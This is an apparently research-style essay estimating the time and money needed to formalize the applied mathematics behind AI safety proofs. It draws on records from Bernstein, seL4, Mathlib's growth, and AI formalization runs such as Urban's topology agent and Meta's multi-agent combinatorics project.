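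At a page a week, formalizing the 4,800 pages in Wiedijk's undergraduate library would take about 96 person-years. At the expert rate it would take 19 to 38, while Wiedijk's own budget is 140. At 150 dollars a page, the library would cost 720,000 dollars, but that price depends almost entirely on the wage. If an employer paid, say, 2,000 dollars a week, the same pages would cost 9.6 million dollars at a page a week.

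The Kepler project provides a rough check on Hales's own benchmark. The project took 20 person-years, and its final text had about 300 pages. At 250 days a year, that is nearly 17 days a page, more than three times the benchmark. Much of the excess presumably went into the three computer programs and the repeated rewriting, which a rate for polished textbook pages was not meant to cover.

A much lower estimate appeared in the same mailing-list discussion. In *Formal verification*, croux (2014) reported hearing from people on large projects that a trained expert could reduce the overhead to a factor of 2 or 3, compared with Neumaier's 40. If both factors are relative to typesetting time, the expert would need only two or three hours a page, several times faster than Avigad and Harrison thought possible on a good day. More likely, the expert's factor is relative to the time it takes to work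 out a rigorous proof, in which case the two factors can't be compared directly.

The discussion also includes a small example of what makes formalization time-consuming. A mathematician had offered a student exercise, which was to prove that if f(x) is greater than x for every real x, then applying f repeatedly produces a sequence that goes to infinity. The informal proof takes three steps. croux explained that formalizing it would require a theorem that an increasing sequence either converges or goes to infinity, another theorem about taking limits on both sides of an equation, and even an explicit step from "f(x) is greater than x" to "f(x) is not equal to x". The exercise was also wrong as stated, because the mathematician had forgotten to require that f be continuous.

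Finding the right lemma also takes time. In HOL Light, users have to cite nearly every theorem by name, and Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

### Four papers with start and finish dates

Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer, has published the most detailed account of how long formalization takes. He used his own work to test whether it is practical to include a computer-checked proof in a paper that presents a new theorem. For each of four pieces of research, he recorded the dates he started and finished writing the formal proof. He didn't record his hours and did other things in the same weeks, so the dates give an upper limit on the time he spent.

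The subjects were all close to cryptography:

- The first paper gives formulas for carrying out any rearrangement of a list through a fixed network of swaps. It was Bernstein's first project with a proof assistant.
- Another analyses how the cost of an attack on certain cryptosystems grows with their size.
- A third proof bounds the number of steps a fast algorithm needs to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Bernstein had not yet written up the paper for it.
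- The last paper is a short course on correcting errors in Goppa codes, which are used to protect data and to build cryptosystems. Bernstein formalized it in Lean and then again in HOL Light.

The table counts calendar days, including weekends, and the last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Proof | Pages formalized | Days | Lines | Days per page | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
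| Swap networks, HOL Light | 4 | 15 | 2,150 | 3.8 | 143 |
| Attack costs, HOL Light | 13 | 23 | 9,951 | 1.8 | 433 |
| Common divisors, HOL Light | — | about 26 | — | — | — |
| Goppa codes, Lean | 5.5 | 15 | 3,632 | 2.7 | 242 |
| Goppa codes, HOL Light | 5.5 | 12 | 9,317 | 2.2 | 776 |

The common-divisor proof has no page count because it replaced a large calculation, not a written argument. Bernstein wrote a 3,711-line script that prints the final version of the proof.

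Hales's benchmark of a week per page is seven calendar days, so Bernstein was two to four times as fast, even as a beginner. Unlike people formalizing a textbook, he had written the proofs himself and did not have to work out what the author meant. The four formalizations took about 13 weeks in total. Bernstein puts the rest of the work on the four papers at a year or more, so formalization added perhaps a quarter to that.

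The lines-per-day column varies more than fivefold for one person using two proof assistants. Bernstein calls line counts "terribly misleading", and his clearest example is the Goppa proofs, which show that length can't be used to predict time. The HOL Light version is 2.6 times as long as the Lean version but took three days less. The comparison provides little evidence about which system is faster, because he had already finished three HOL Light projects and had just worked through the same theorems in Lean.

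Bernstein gives several reasons for the mismatch. He could produce many lines in seconds by copying and pasting or by running a script, which generated many of the lines in the attack-cost proof. He might then lose a minute because he had given the prover the wrong lemma, or because HOL Light did not treat a symbol as a function. In Lean he sometimes waited ten seconds for a response, and he split one long proof into 20 extra lemmas to keep the editor usable. He found that the ratio of formal to informal length in his own work depended mostly on how much he happened to copy, contrary to de Bruijn's claim that the ratio is constant.

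His output works out to about 52,000 to 280,000 lines a year, well above the 10,000 to 25,000 of the Kepler and seL4 projects. Scripts and copying explain some of the difference. Project size probably explains more, because one person finishing 10,000 lines in three weeks doesn't have to coordinate with colleagues or repair proofs that their changes broke.

The dates also leave out part of the work of checking that the formal statements match the original mathematics. After finishing the Goppa proofs, Bernstein spent up to a week on an appendix that included 25 pages comparing each definition and theorem in the paper with its Lean and HOL Light versions. The paper has five and a half pages of mathematics, and the appendix took up to a quarter as long as the two sets of proofs.

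### When the background is missing

Even these small projects needed mathematics that the libraries lacked, or that Bernstein could prove faster than he could find. What he regarded as background made up 37 per cent of the Goppa proofs in Lean and 54 per cent in HOL Light, by compressed size. In HOL Light, for example, he had to define the degree of a polynomial over a general ring and prove its basic properties, while Lean already had a definition.

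Two of Bernstein's other recent papers have no computer-checked proofs, because too much background was missing. He estimates that filling it in would take a few months for each paper. These are forecasts, unlike the dates for the other four papers, but he gives specific reasons for them.

One paper shows that a common method of strengthening cryptosystems can remove most of their security. Its theorems cover every possible attack, so formalizing them requires a definition of algorithms that can make random choices and query an external function. Proof assistants have definitions for some kinds of algorithm, but Bernstein did not find everything he needed. He notes that one published HOL4 formalization was presented as showing that a computer can recognize prime numbers in polynomial time, although its developers had never formally defined the class of polynomial-time problems.

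The other paper is about the geometry of certain lattices from number theory. Most of the missing pieces are classical theorems, including results of Kummer, Dirichlet's unit theorem and the Brauer–Siegel theorem, and each appears in the paper only as a citation.

In two of Bernstein's six cases, missing background would have raised the time needed from weeks to months. He attributes this to an unlucky choice of topics, and expects other people to formalize such background when their own papers need it. That may well happen for popular subjects like number theory. His expectation is less reassuring for the missing applied mathematics, because someone has to be the first to need each piece.

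### The seL4 kernel

Safety proofs for AI systems would resemble software verification in that both show that a particular artefact meets a specification. The best-documented example of such verification is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, and seL4's main purpose is to keep programs from interfering with each other. Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter has flown using seL4.

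The first proof established functional correctness, meaning that the C code can do only what the specification allows. It took about 20 person-years over four years and more than 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is about 20 lines of proof for each line of C, and about 500 lines of C per person-year. The team later added proofs of security properties and support for new hardware, and the total grew to more than 600,000 lines.

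Klein and colleagues conclude that the verification cost less than traditional certification of high-assurance software, but about five times as much as good ordinary engineering for embedded systems. Klein (2016) put the second ratio at 2 to 3 in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, his slides for a meeting that year, but did not show how he derived it.

The original proof dates from 2005 to 2009, but seven years later the team was still updating it as the kernel changed. One of the slides reads "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." None of the person-year figures for finished theorems include this maintenance work, which a library that other people build on would need. The completed Kepler proof needed similar repairs when Harrison changed how HOL Light's analysis library handles limits.

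### Predicting effort from a specification

Klein and colleagues summarize three studies in which the seL4 team used its own project history to look for early signs of how much work a proof would take.

One study compared the size of the specification with the size of the code for each operation that programs can ask the kernel to perform, and found a correlation of about 0.9. A standard industry method that sizes software from its user requirements had a correlation of only 0.19 on the same code.

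Another study compared the length of proofs with the person-weeks spent on them. Across nine large pieces of the project, a straight line accounted for 91 per cent of the variation, and the fit was equally good for 24 individual contributions. This result and Bernstein's can both be true, though they appear to conflict, because fast and slow stretches average out over months of work by one team in one style. The slope of the line differed considerably depending on whether the team counted the finished text or every change along the way, and some of the effort figures were self-reported.

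The third study found that proof length grows with the square of the statement's size, measured by the number of different definitions the statement depends on. Doubling the number of definitions from 100 to 200 would then make the proof about four times as long. If this relationship holds, splitting a large specification into independent parts would save a great deal of work.

Together, the three results suggest that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Klein and colleagues caution that this relationship cannot yet be used to predict effort. The multiplier varies widely between projects, so a team would have to finish part of its own proof to find it. The fit is also much weaker unless one ignores definitions in the statement that the proof never uses. Nobody knows for certain which definitions those are until the proof exists, though the researchers argue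 that an experienced engineer could guess.

The rule is less useful for a library of mathematics. In Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, it held reasonably well for only about 50 of some 200 entries, most notably those about software verification. A theorem with a short statement can need a very long proof, as Fermat's Last Theorem does. An estimate based on specification size might work for the safety proof of a particular controller if the theorems it needs about differential equations have already been formalized, but it would not predict how long those theorems take to formalize.

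AI systems make better data possible because software can count tokens automatically. Some advocates of formal methods in AI safety want developers to publish the verification burden, the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with only basic testing. If an AI agent uses 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. Developers would keep the model and tools fixed, log the tokens for each stage separately, and report the spread across tasks as well as the average. Klein and colleagues' comparison of seL4 with ordinary engineering implies a burden of about 5.

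The amount of work that proofs take relative to programs matters for AI safety because some plans for controlling untrusted AI systems assume that the people checking a system have less computing power than the system. If proofs take ten times as much work as programs, and the checkers have to supply them, the checkers can verify only small, critical components.

A single ratio would still hide the work of building a missing library. The first team to verify a noisy tank controller might have to formalize stochastic calculus and would report an enormous burden, while the next team could import the result and report a small one. Teams would have to report library work separately for the ratio to help estimate the applied gap.

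### Projects that never reached the record

Nearly all these figures come from finished projects. When Wiedijk wrote his estimate, for example, Mizar users had already put years into the Jordan curve theorem without finishing it, and a table of finished theorems would have left those years out. Such omissions usually make the work of formalization look smaller and more predictable than it is.

There is also a bias toward overestimating the work. Teams choose landmark theorems partly because they are hard, and a page of the Kepler proof is probably more work to formalize than a page of an introductory textbook on control theory. But landmarks also attract talent. Carleson's theorem drew 28 contributors, and it is hard to imagine as many volunteering to formalize a chapter on the stability of numerical schemes. An organization that wanted such a chapter might have to pay for it, and the volunteer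 projects have no record of pay rates.

Bernstein warns against extrapolating from his own cases because they may not be representative. He would like other authors to publish how long their formalizations took, along with their line counts.

There are hardly any records of applied mathematics projects to extrapolate from. Min and colleagues list two scientific projects among their examples. One, on chemical physics in Lean, took a year. The other, a formalization of applied partial differential equations in HOL Light, began in 2022, and they list it as ongoing. Of all their examples, it is the closest to the applied mathematics that still needs formalizing.

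## How much applied mathematics is missing

There seems to be no published count of the pages of applied mathematics that still need formalizing, and a rate per page can't be turned into a total without one. A rough estimate, based on the subjects that safety proofs use, is 12 to 40 textbooks, or about 5,000 to 16,000 pages. This is a small part of the 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks that Gloeckle and colleagues think modern research relies on. The estimate leaves out facts about particular machines and materials, which people have to measure.

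### What the libraries hold, subject by subject

The most direct evidence of what Lean lacks is the Lean community's *Missing undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, an undated web page that compares Mathlib with the French university curriculum. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Question about Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, looked up one topic listed as missing, the special linear group, and found it in Mathlib. The Lean developer Kim Morrison replied that the list is often out of date. The page therefore tends to overstate the gaps in the subjects it covers, but it has no headings for control theory, hybrid systems, learning theory or physics.

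**Ordinary differential equations**, such as the one for the noise-free tank, are the best covered applied subject. Besides the theorems that the tank needed, Rothgang lists the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which describes how systems with two variables behave in the long run, as available in at least one proof assistant. The Lean community's list of missing topics includes linear systems, the stability of equilibrium points, and a theorem that a solution which stops existing at some time must first leave every bounded closed region. That last theorem matters for safety because it turns a proof that the state stays in a safe region into a proof that the solution lasts for all time. A single tank needs none of these missing topics, but ten connected tanks form a linear system, and showing that they settle down requires results about stability.

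On an Isabelle forum, a user named Mark asked whether Isabelle had a similar list of topics. Another user didn't think so, but believed Isabelle had a fair amount of undergraduate differential equations, measure theory and probability, and was somewhat weaker in algebra.

**Partial differential equations** describe quantities that vary in space as well as time, such as the temperature inside a badly mixed tank. The Lean community lists the heat and wave equations as missing, along with weak solutions. A weak solution satisfies the equation only after averaging against smooth functions, so it can have kinks and jumps. *What's missing in Mathlib?* (Kudryashov, 2024) also lists the Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem, which guarantees solutions when all the functions are given by power series. By August 2026, Rothgang counted that theorem as formalized in some system, though not necessarily in Mathlib.

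Individual researchers no longer have to wait for the library to cover the mathematics they need. AI systems have written formal proofs about fluid equations, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model can verify their own results. But material written for one paper helps the next author only if someone generalizes it and adds it to a shared library.

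Formal coverage of **stochastic processes** has changed fastest. The Lean community still lists the Gaussian (normal) distribution as missing, yet Brownian motion, which is built from it, already exists in Lean. A project on Brownian motion and stochastic integrals is continuing. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes the AI-assisted formalization of a probability textbook. It distinguishes this kind of library building from the many textbook projects that mainly test what AI models can do. Much of the remaining work is making results fit together. For example, Coelho's first version of Itô's formula did not cover the tank's quadratic certificate.

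Lean has less formalized work on **control theory and hybrid systems**. A hybrid system combines continuous change with abrupt switches, as a thermostat does. Lean FRO's history, which runs to September 2026, lists new libraries for statistics, economics and computer science, but none for control. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs does include tools for verifying hybrid systems.

Optimization and numerical analysis account for more than 30 entries on the Lean community's list, including minimizing a convex function, Newton's method, and the convergence of Euler's method for differential equations. Rounding error is a separate problem, because a controller computes with rounded numbers and a proof about exact real numbers does not cover the program that runs. Rocq has a library for floating-point arithmetic called Flocq, but Lean users cannot import it directly.

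**Learning theory** bounds how often a trained model will be wrong on data it has not seen. Lean has several young projects in related areas. Lean FRO records the release of TorchLean, which connects Lean to the PyTorch software for training neural networks, in May 2026, and the launch of the statistics library StatLib a month later. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a library meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. However, the launch of a library is weak evidence of how much it covers, and a safety proof might need any of a large number of bounds.

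Physics has a Lean library, Physlib. An AI-written library called EpsilonEridani already builds on it, according to the *TauCeti* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package registry.

Mathlib also has gaps in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, which matters for drones because a drone's orientation is a point in a curved space of rotations. Rammal and colleagues describe these gaps as large in their slides, in contrast to Mathlib's strength in algebra.

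### Proofs, definitions and measured facts

Missing proofs can wait, as the tank example showed, but missing definitions hold up everything that depends on them. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Alex Kontorovich (2025) writes that formal libraries lack the definitions he needs to even state most of the theorems that interest him, and he thinks the libraries would have to grow by orders of magnitude before he could do research with them. Someone who wants to prove a safety property of a weak solution has the same problem until a library defines weak solutions.

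The remaining kind of gap is a missing domain model, whose content is empirical. The tank's equation, for example, contains a cooling rate of 0.1 and a heating rate of 8. A physics textbook explains why heat loss is roughly proportional to the temperature difference, but both rates have to be measured for the particular vessel. Engineers can use a formal physics library to prove what follows from a law, but not to prove that a given pump obeys it.

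The empirical part is larger for a laboratory process. The American think tank IFP uses the Western blot, a test that separates proteins by size to identify them, as an example of what formalized science might involve. Automated versions link several machines, with people stepping in at various points, and two steps that each work correctly can interact to cause a fault. A formal model would have to describe every machine and what the people do between them, and no textbook states that description as a theorem.

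Page counts measure missing definitions and proofs, since textbooks consist largely of these and theorems, but they don't measure missing domain models. A 400-page book on heat transfer may not contain the cooling rate of a particular vessel, yet once measured, that rate takes one line of Lean to state. The work is in establishing that the line is correct, and the time this takes belongs in estimates of provable-safety timelines rather than of library size.

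Some subjects combine mathematics that can be formalized with assumptions about the world. In learning theory, for example, a theorem typically assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. The theorem and its proof belong in a library, but whether the assumption holds for a deployed system is an empirical question that formalizing all of learning theory would not settle.

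### How large is all of mathematics?

Published plans for formalizing mathematics use very different targets, and it is easy to quote the cost of one against the size of another.

Gloeckle and colleagues chose their 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks to cover the definitions and tools that would let people state the vast majority of modern research theorems. Proving those theorems would take additional work. If every book took 130,000 lines to formalize, like their combinatorics text, the whole set would take between 130 million and 1.3 billion lines.

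*Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) quotes a larger estimate from the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, that all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. *Formalizing All Indexed Mathematics as a Benchmark for General Reasoning* (Mayeux, 2026) gives an outer limit of 4.5 million publications, the number listed in the main database. Together, these figures imply about 2,200 lines per publication, or eight to nine pages at the combinatorics rate of 260 lines a page. That seems low for a typical paper and its share of the background, but the two estimates are roughly compatible.

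IFP's proposal, the Infinity Project, would spend $112.5 million over five years to formalize "the entirety of mathematics". A board would award the money to mathematics institutes through a contest. Experts would first translate statements into Lean by hand, and AI systems trained on those translations would then translate the rest. The same budget would also pay for AI agents that create new mathematics and for demonstrations in science and technology.

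Even if all 112.5 million dollars went to formalization, that would be only 25 dollars for each publication in Mayeux's count, or between 11,250 and 112,500 dollars for each of Gloeckle and colleagues' textbooks. The proposed budget is therefore far more plausible for shared groundwork than for the entire literature. The proposal doesn't single out applied subjects for the library, so it is little help in estimating how much applied mathematics is missing.

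### A much smaller applied core

Safety proofs about physical systems need only a fraction of the mathematics in the research literature. Much of that literature belongs to fields such as algebraic geometry and number theory, which a proof about a heated tank does not use. Applied proofs also tend to reuse the same theorems. The proofs for the two versions of the tank needed Grönwall's inequality, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, Itô's formula and a maximal inequality, and a proof about a chemical reactor or a battery could well start from the same four.

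The table below shows how many standard textbooks someone would need to formalize for each subject on the list, allowing for what Lean already has. The counts are judgements, not measurements. Differential geometry is included under physics.

| Subject | Main gap in Lean | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential equations | Proofs | 1–2 |
| Partial differential equations | Definitions and proofs | 3–9 |
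| Stochastic processes | Proofs in a usable form | 1–4 |
| Control and hybrid systems | Definitions and proofs | 2–6 |
| Optimization | Proofs | 1–3 |
| Numerical analysis with rounding error | Definitions and proofs | 2–6 |
| Learning theory | Definitions and proofs | 1–4 |
| Physics | Definitions, proofs and domain models | 1–6 |
| Total | | 12–40 |

At Wiedijk's figure of 400 pages a book, the 12 to 40 books come to 4,800 to 16,000 pages. The lower total happens to equal his estimate for a library of all undergraduate mathematics. At 260 lines of code a page, the core would need 1.2 to 4.2 million lines, or between half and nearly twice the size of today's Mathlib.

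The estimate for partial differential equations has the widest range because the field lacks a single general theory. Heat flow, elastic materials and moving fluids each need their own methods, so the number of books to formalize depends on which machines people want to verify. The estimate for learning theory is uncertain because nobody knows which of its bounds will be tight enough for safety proofs.

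Overlap between books would lower the total, because a library needs each result only once. Most introductions to control theory, for example, cover the stability of linear systems, which also appears in books on differential equations.

Formalizing the prerequisites that the textbooks cite but don't prove could raise the total much further. Asher gives an example from pure mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof is short but depends on class field theory, a branch of number theory that was missing from Mathlib. One formalization assumed two results from class field theory without proof and took roughly 33,000 lines. Another proved everything it used and took 1.2 million lines, about 36 times as many.

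A multiplier of that size is unlikely for the whole applied core, because applied textbooks rest mainly on calculus, linear algebra and measure theory, which Mathlib covers much better than it covered class field theory. A factor of two or three is plausible, especially where a proof needs differential geometry. Doubling the upper estimate gives 80 textbooks, which is still less than a tenth of Gloeckle and colleagues' lowest figure.

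The larger risk is the choice of scope. Goldhaber and Omohundro want to codify every engineering discipline, which would include materials science, electronics, chemical engineering and many other fields, and could easily require hundreds of books. The estimate of 12 to 40 books covers general theory that many safety proofs would share, and leaves the specialized theory of each industry to whoever first needs it.

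### Human growth has become linear

*The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that Mathlib grew ninefold in two years, with 73 contributors. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) reports a further 25 per cent growth in five months. The first three counts in the table leave out blank lines and comments. The later counts probably include them, so the table somewhat exaggerates the growth between 2020 and 2024.

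| Date | Lines in Mathlib | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | 15,000 | *The Lean mathematical library* |
| 2019 | 140,000 | *The Lean mathematical library* |
| May 2020 | 170,000 | *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* |
| June 2024 | 1.56 million | Lean FRO |
| March 2026 | 2.2 million | Gloeckle and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 2.5 million | Asher |

From June 2024 to September 2026, the library gained about 420,000 lines a year. Gloeckle and colleagues describe its recent growth as approximately linear, after rapid acceleration early on. Commelin (2021) had already noted in *mathlib growth* that the number of contributors was rising while the number of lines added each month was not. One explanation he considered was that an old contributor stopped for every new one who started.

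Review is also likely to slow formalization. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools that Mathlib's maintainers have built to avoid being overloaded, including programs that point out common mistakes to contributors and help sort incoming work. These tools save time on each contribution, but someone still has to read it.

Kontorovich argued that formal libraries would never catch up with mathematics if people alone did the formalizing. He assumed that both grow exponentially and that mathematics grows faster. If so, the share of mathematics in formal libraries would keep shrinking unless automation sped up formalization.

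The inequality is doubtful if it compares percentage growth rates. Mathlib is growing by 420,000 lines a year, or about 17 per cent. To match that rate, mathematicians would have to add some 750,000 publications a year to the 4.5 million in Mayeux's count, far more than they write. Kontorovich's pessimism is better founded in absolute terms, and Mayeux agrees that the volume of new publications is still much higher than the volume of formalization. Because Mathlib's growth is linear, its percentage rate also falls every year, which makes the long-run prospect worse than Kontorovich assumed.

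For the applied core, however, it hardly matters whether formalization keeps pace with new mathematics, because the main theorems are decades old and the standard textbooks change slowly. A library growing at any steady rate can eventually cover them, so the main question is how long that will take.

At 420,000 lines a year, formalizing Gloeckle and colleagues' textbooks would take between 310 and 3,100 years. The applied core would take 3 to 10 years if every Mathlib contributor worked on nothing else, but volunteers choose topics that interest them. If, for illustration, a tenth of the new lines went to the core, it would take 30 to 100 years. At that pace, with only people writing the library, routine safety proofs backed by a full library could be expected in the second half of this century or later.

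### Why the human rate no longer sets the pace

In 2026, AI systems formalized mathematics faster than that extrapolation predicted. On 4 November, the company Axiom released a Lean formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that hundreds of mathematicians have been writing since 2005. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the text has roughly 7,500 pages and the formal version has about 16 million lines. Mathlib would need 38 years to add that many lines at its recent rate.

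The formalization of the Stacks Project is better evidence about libraries than the Fermat proof, whose background results cover special cases. The Stacks Project is a collection of general definitions and theorems that other people cite, and its length falls inside the estimated range for the applied core. Producing enough formal text is therefore no longer the obstacle.

The comparison makes applied mathematics look easier to formalize than it is. Axiom credits the Lean and Mathlib communities with years of work that made the project possible, and Mathlib is strongest in algebra. In partial differential equations or control theory, AI agents would have less existing work to build on and would have to design more of the definitions themselves. The Stacks text is also unusually well suited to translation because its editors require a proof for every theorem, an explicit statement of every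 assumption and a reference for every step, and few engineering textbooks come close to that standard.

A large volume of formalized mathematics is also worth little if nobody can build on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, seven Lean and Mathlib experts in all, discuss the sphere packing proof, which the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete. The original team found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than writing a good version from scratch, still with help from AI. The paper concludes that a poor formalization of existing results is worse than none, because it can discourage people from doing the work properly. This may be too pessimistic about generated code in general. Rammal and colleagues report that material from their AI-written textbook library helped solve an outside test problem on Fourier series. The problem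 was about theorems of Dirichlet and Fejér that the Lean community still lists as missing from Mathlib.

One response is to build a separate library. Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, is an open-source Lean library in which AI systems write and review all the mathematics, so human reviewers do not have to read every line. People decide what it should contain, in planning documents called roadmaps, and write the review criteria. The project aims to cover "foundational mathematics", roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know, including Sobolev spaces, the usual setting for weak solutions. That scope is close to what the applied core needs.

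People still have to write the roadmaps, and Tau Ceti expects each one to require deep expertise in its subject. Contributors also currently pay for the AI systems that write their code. Both conditions favour subjects with enthusiastic experts. Every item on Rothgang's August 2026 list of notable AI formalizations is pure mathematics. The list includes the odd-order theorem, the Green–Tao theorem on prime numbers and the 17 wallpaper groups, as well as formalizations of the Stacks Project and the classification of finite simple groups that were then under way.

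## What AI formalization runs have cost

In the winter of 2025–26, two AI runs each turned textbook mathematics into about 130,000 lines of formal text. One cost about 100 dollars in subscription fees and the other about 100,000 dollars in metered charges. Discounted subscriptions account for much of the gap, and wasted work for some of the rest. AI runs take far less calendar time than people do, but the savings in money are much smaller and sometimes doubtful.

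| Run | System | Lines | Elapsed time | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology, much of a textbook | One agent, mostly ChatGPT 5.2 | 130,000 | 2 weeks | About $100 in subscription fees |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Gauss | 60,000 on top of 20,000 by people | 5 days, after almost 2 years of human work | None |
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook | 30,000 agent runs of Claude Opus 4.5 | 130,000 | 1 week | About $100,000 |
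| Parts of 26 textbooks | AutoformBot, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 | 484,000 | About a week per book | Token counts only |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of Claude agents | 13 million | 11 days | Output tokens only |

### A topology textbook for 100 dollars

The cheapest run used a single AI agent. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how the agent formalized much of the general topology in James Munkres's standard textbook, 241 pages in all. The agent wrote for Megalodon, a proof assistant so little known that the underlying model has probably seen few examples of its language.

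The agent reads a file of working rules, writes some definitions or proofs, runs the checker, fixes the errors and carries on until it stops. After a minute without activity, a script sends the same short prompt again. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. He revised the rules, which went through 14 versions, wrote a few small tools, and occasionally told the agent which theorem to finish first. One rule forbids throwing away useful work, because the agent once discarded 9,000 lines, more than a day's output, by going back to an old version.

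The agent wrote about 30,000 lines in roughly its first month, on plans costing 20 dollars a month. Urban then moved to a 200-dollar plan, and the agent wrote another 130,000 lines in two weeks. The 100-dollar figure is half the monthly fee for that second plan.

Urban also ran a tool that converts usage into metered prices. Its readings rose by roughly 890 dollars in just under three days. At that rate, two weeks would have cost about 4,400 dollars, more than 40 times what he paid. He wonders whether suppliers are subsidizing subscriptions to win customers. If they are, a budget for a whole library should use the metered price.

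The most wasteful episode came from the order of topics in the book. The Tietze extension theorem lets you extend a continuous function from a closed part of a suitable space to the whole space. Its proof adds up an infinite series of functions, but the convergence results that the agent needed come eight sections later. The agent first tried to do without them by writing out the series term by term, up to the twelfth. This took almost four hours and produced about 6,000 lines that were of no use to the final proof. The agent then moved the convergence material forward and finished with a proof of 10,369 lines. Urban notes that a hidden dependency like this can be a serious obstacle for human formalizers too.

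### Finishing a proof that people had planned

The company Math, Inc. is known for using its system Gauss to formalize the sphere packing theorem and a strong form of the prime number theorem. Rammal and colleagues class both formalizations as partly manual and partly automatic. Who did what is better documented for the sphere packing run, but Gloeckle and colleagues note that the company did not disclose how much computing it used.

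Before Gauss contributed, the human team had spent almost two years on dimension 8 and written about 20,000 lines. They had defined packings and their density, stated the main theorem and developed much of the theory of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions that the proof uses. They had also written a blueprint, a plan that breaks the argument into small steps. Some of this took judgement. For example, the proof integrates functions along paths in the complex plane, and the team chose rectangular paths because Mathlib had the key theorem only for rectangles.

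Working from this material, Gauss completed the proof in five days and brought the code to 80,000 lines. A further pass cut it to 60,000. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* reports that this clean-up was harder than generating the proof. Gauss had written single proofs hundreds of lines long, lemmas for facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2, and special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

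In *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), Jeremy Avigad writes that Gauss's success depended on almost two years of creative work and planning by the human participants. Most of them were early-career researchers, and they had not expected a company to finish the project. Gauss then verified the 24-dimensional case without further input from the team, but that proof builds on the 8-dimensional one, so it also benefited from their groundwork.

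### How a multi-agent run works

A single agent would take too long over a long book, so Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta had many agents work on the combinatorics textbook in parallel. They borrowed their methods from software teams:

1. **Choosing targets.** An AI model reads the book and lists its important definitions and theorems. These were the 340 target statements.
2. **Sketching.** An agent takes a chapter and writes its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
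3. **Proving.** Another agent takes one unproved theorem, works on a private copy of the code and submits its changes, typically around 100 lines.
4. **Reviewing.** One reviewer agent compares the statements with the book, and a second checks the quality of the code. Either can reject the change or send it back, for up to ten rounds.
5. **Merging.** Approved changes wait in a queue. The system rebuilds the project with each change before accepting it, so the shared version always compiles.
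6. **Tracking problems.** An agent that gets stuck writes a short note in a shared folder. Maintainer agents pick up these notes, while others close the ones already solved, look for duplicated code and compare progress with the list of targets.

Writing the first statements took almost none of the tokens. Proving took 30 per cent, reviewing 6 per cent, and the maintainers' repairs 54 per cent.

Rammal and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, later built AutoformBot, which plans the work more tightly. A long-running agent called the orchestrator reads the book and makes a graph of tasks, in which work on a theorem can't start until the definitions it uses are done. When a task fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes a guide that the next worker must read. A supervisor rechecks the affected target statements after every merge and creates repair tasks for those that fail. AutoformBot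 also merges changes in batches, and if a batch doesn't compile, it splits the batch to find the faulty change.

The group tested the system on a short combinatorics book with 39 targets, removing one part at a time to measure how much each contributed. With 600 million tokens, the full system finished 77 per cent of the targets. It finished 64 per cent without the orchestrator's replanning, 57 per cent without the guides, and 51 per cent without the supervisor. The choice of model mattered at least as much. In a separate comparison with twice as many tokens, AutoformBot finished 92 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 46 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results come from one small book, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others.

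### Where 100,000 dollars went

Most of the cost of the combinatorics formalization came from the text the model read. Each time an agent takes a turn, the model processes the whole conversation so far, and an average agent took about 55 turns. The model read 83 billion tokens, about 150 times the 561 million it wrote. At full price, these tokens would have cost $430,000.

Suppliers charge much less for text they have stored from an earlier turn. The logs did not record how much of the input qualified for this discount, so Gloeckle and colleagues estimated it. For a conversation of T turns, the full input price is proportional to 0.5T² + 0.5T, and the discounted price to 0.05T² + 3.05T. At T = 55, the discount removes almost four fifths of the input cost. Output adds $14,000, bringing the total to about $100,000, or $200 per page and $300 per target statement.

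Only a fifth of the tokens went to agents whose changes reached the shared code. The shares below are calculated from Gloeckle and colleagues' token counts for each outcome.

| Outcome | Agent runs | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Change merged | 3,490 | 20% |
| Lost in a restart or a failed merge | 6,120 | 52% |
| Blocked by another task | 4,668 | 10% |
| No change submitted | 14,192 | 9% |
| Ran out of review rounds or turns | 987 | 8% |
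| Approved but never merged | 589 | 2% |

The 9 per cent for runs that submitted nothing was probably not wasted, because most of those runs must have been reviewers. The largest loss came early on, when a shared file system could not keep up and the team had to restart the run several times.

The merge queue caused further losses. While a change waited, other changes altered the code around it, so its agent had to revise it and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed a note about the problem, which caused the system to launch more agents, and these made the queue longer. The system also kept relaunching agents on blocked tasks without checking whether the tasks were still blocked.

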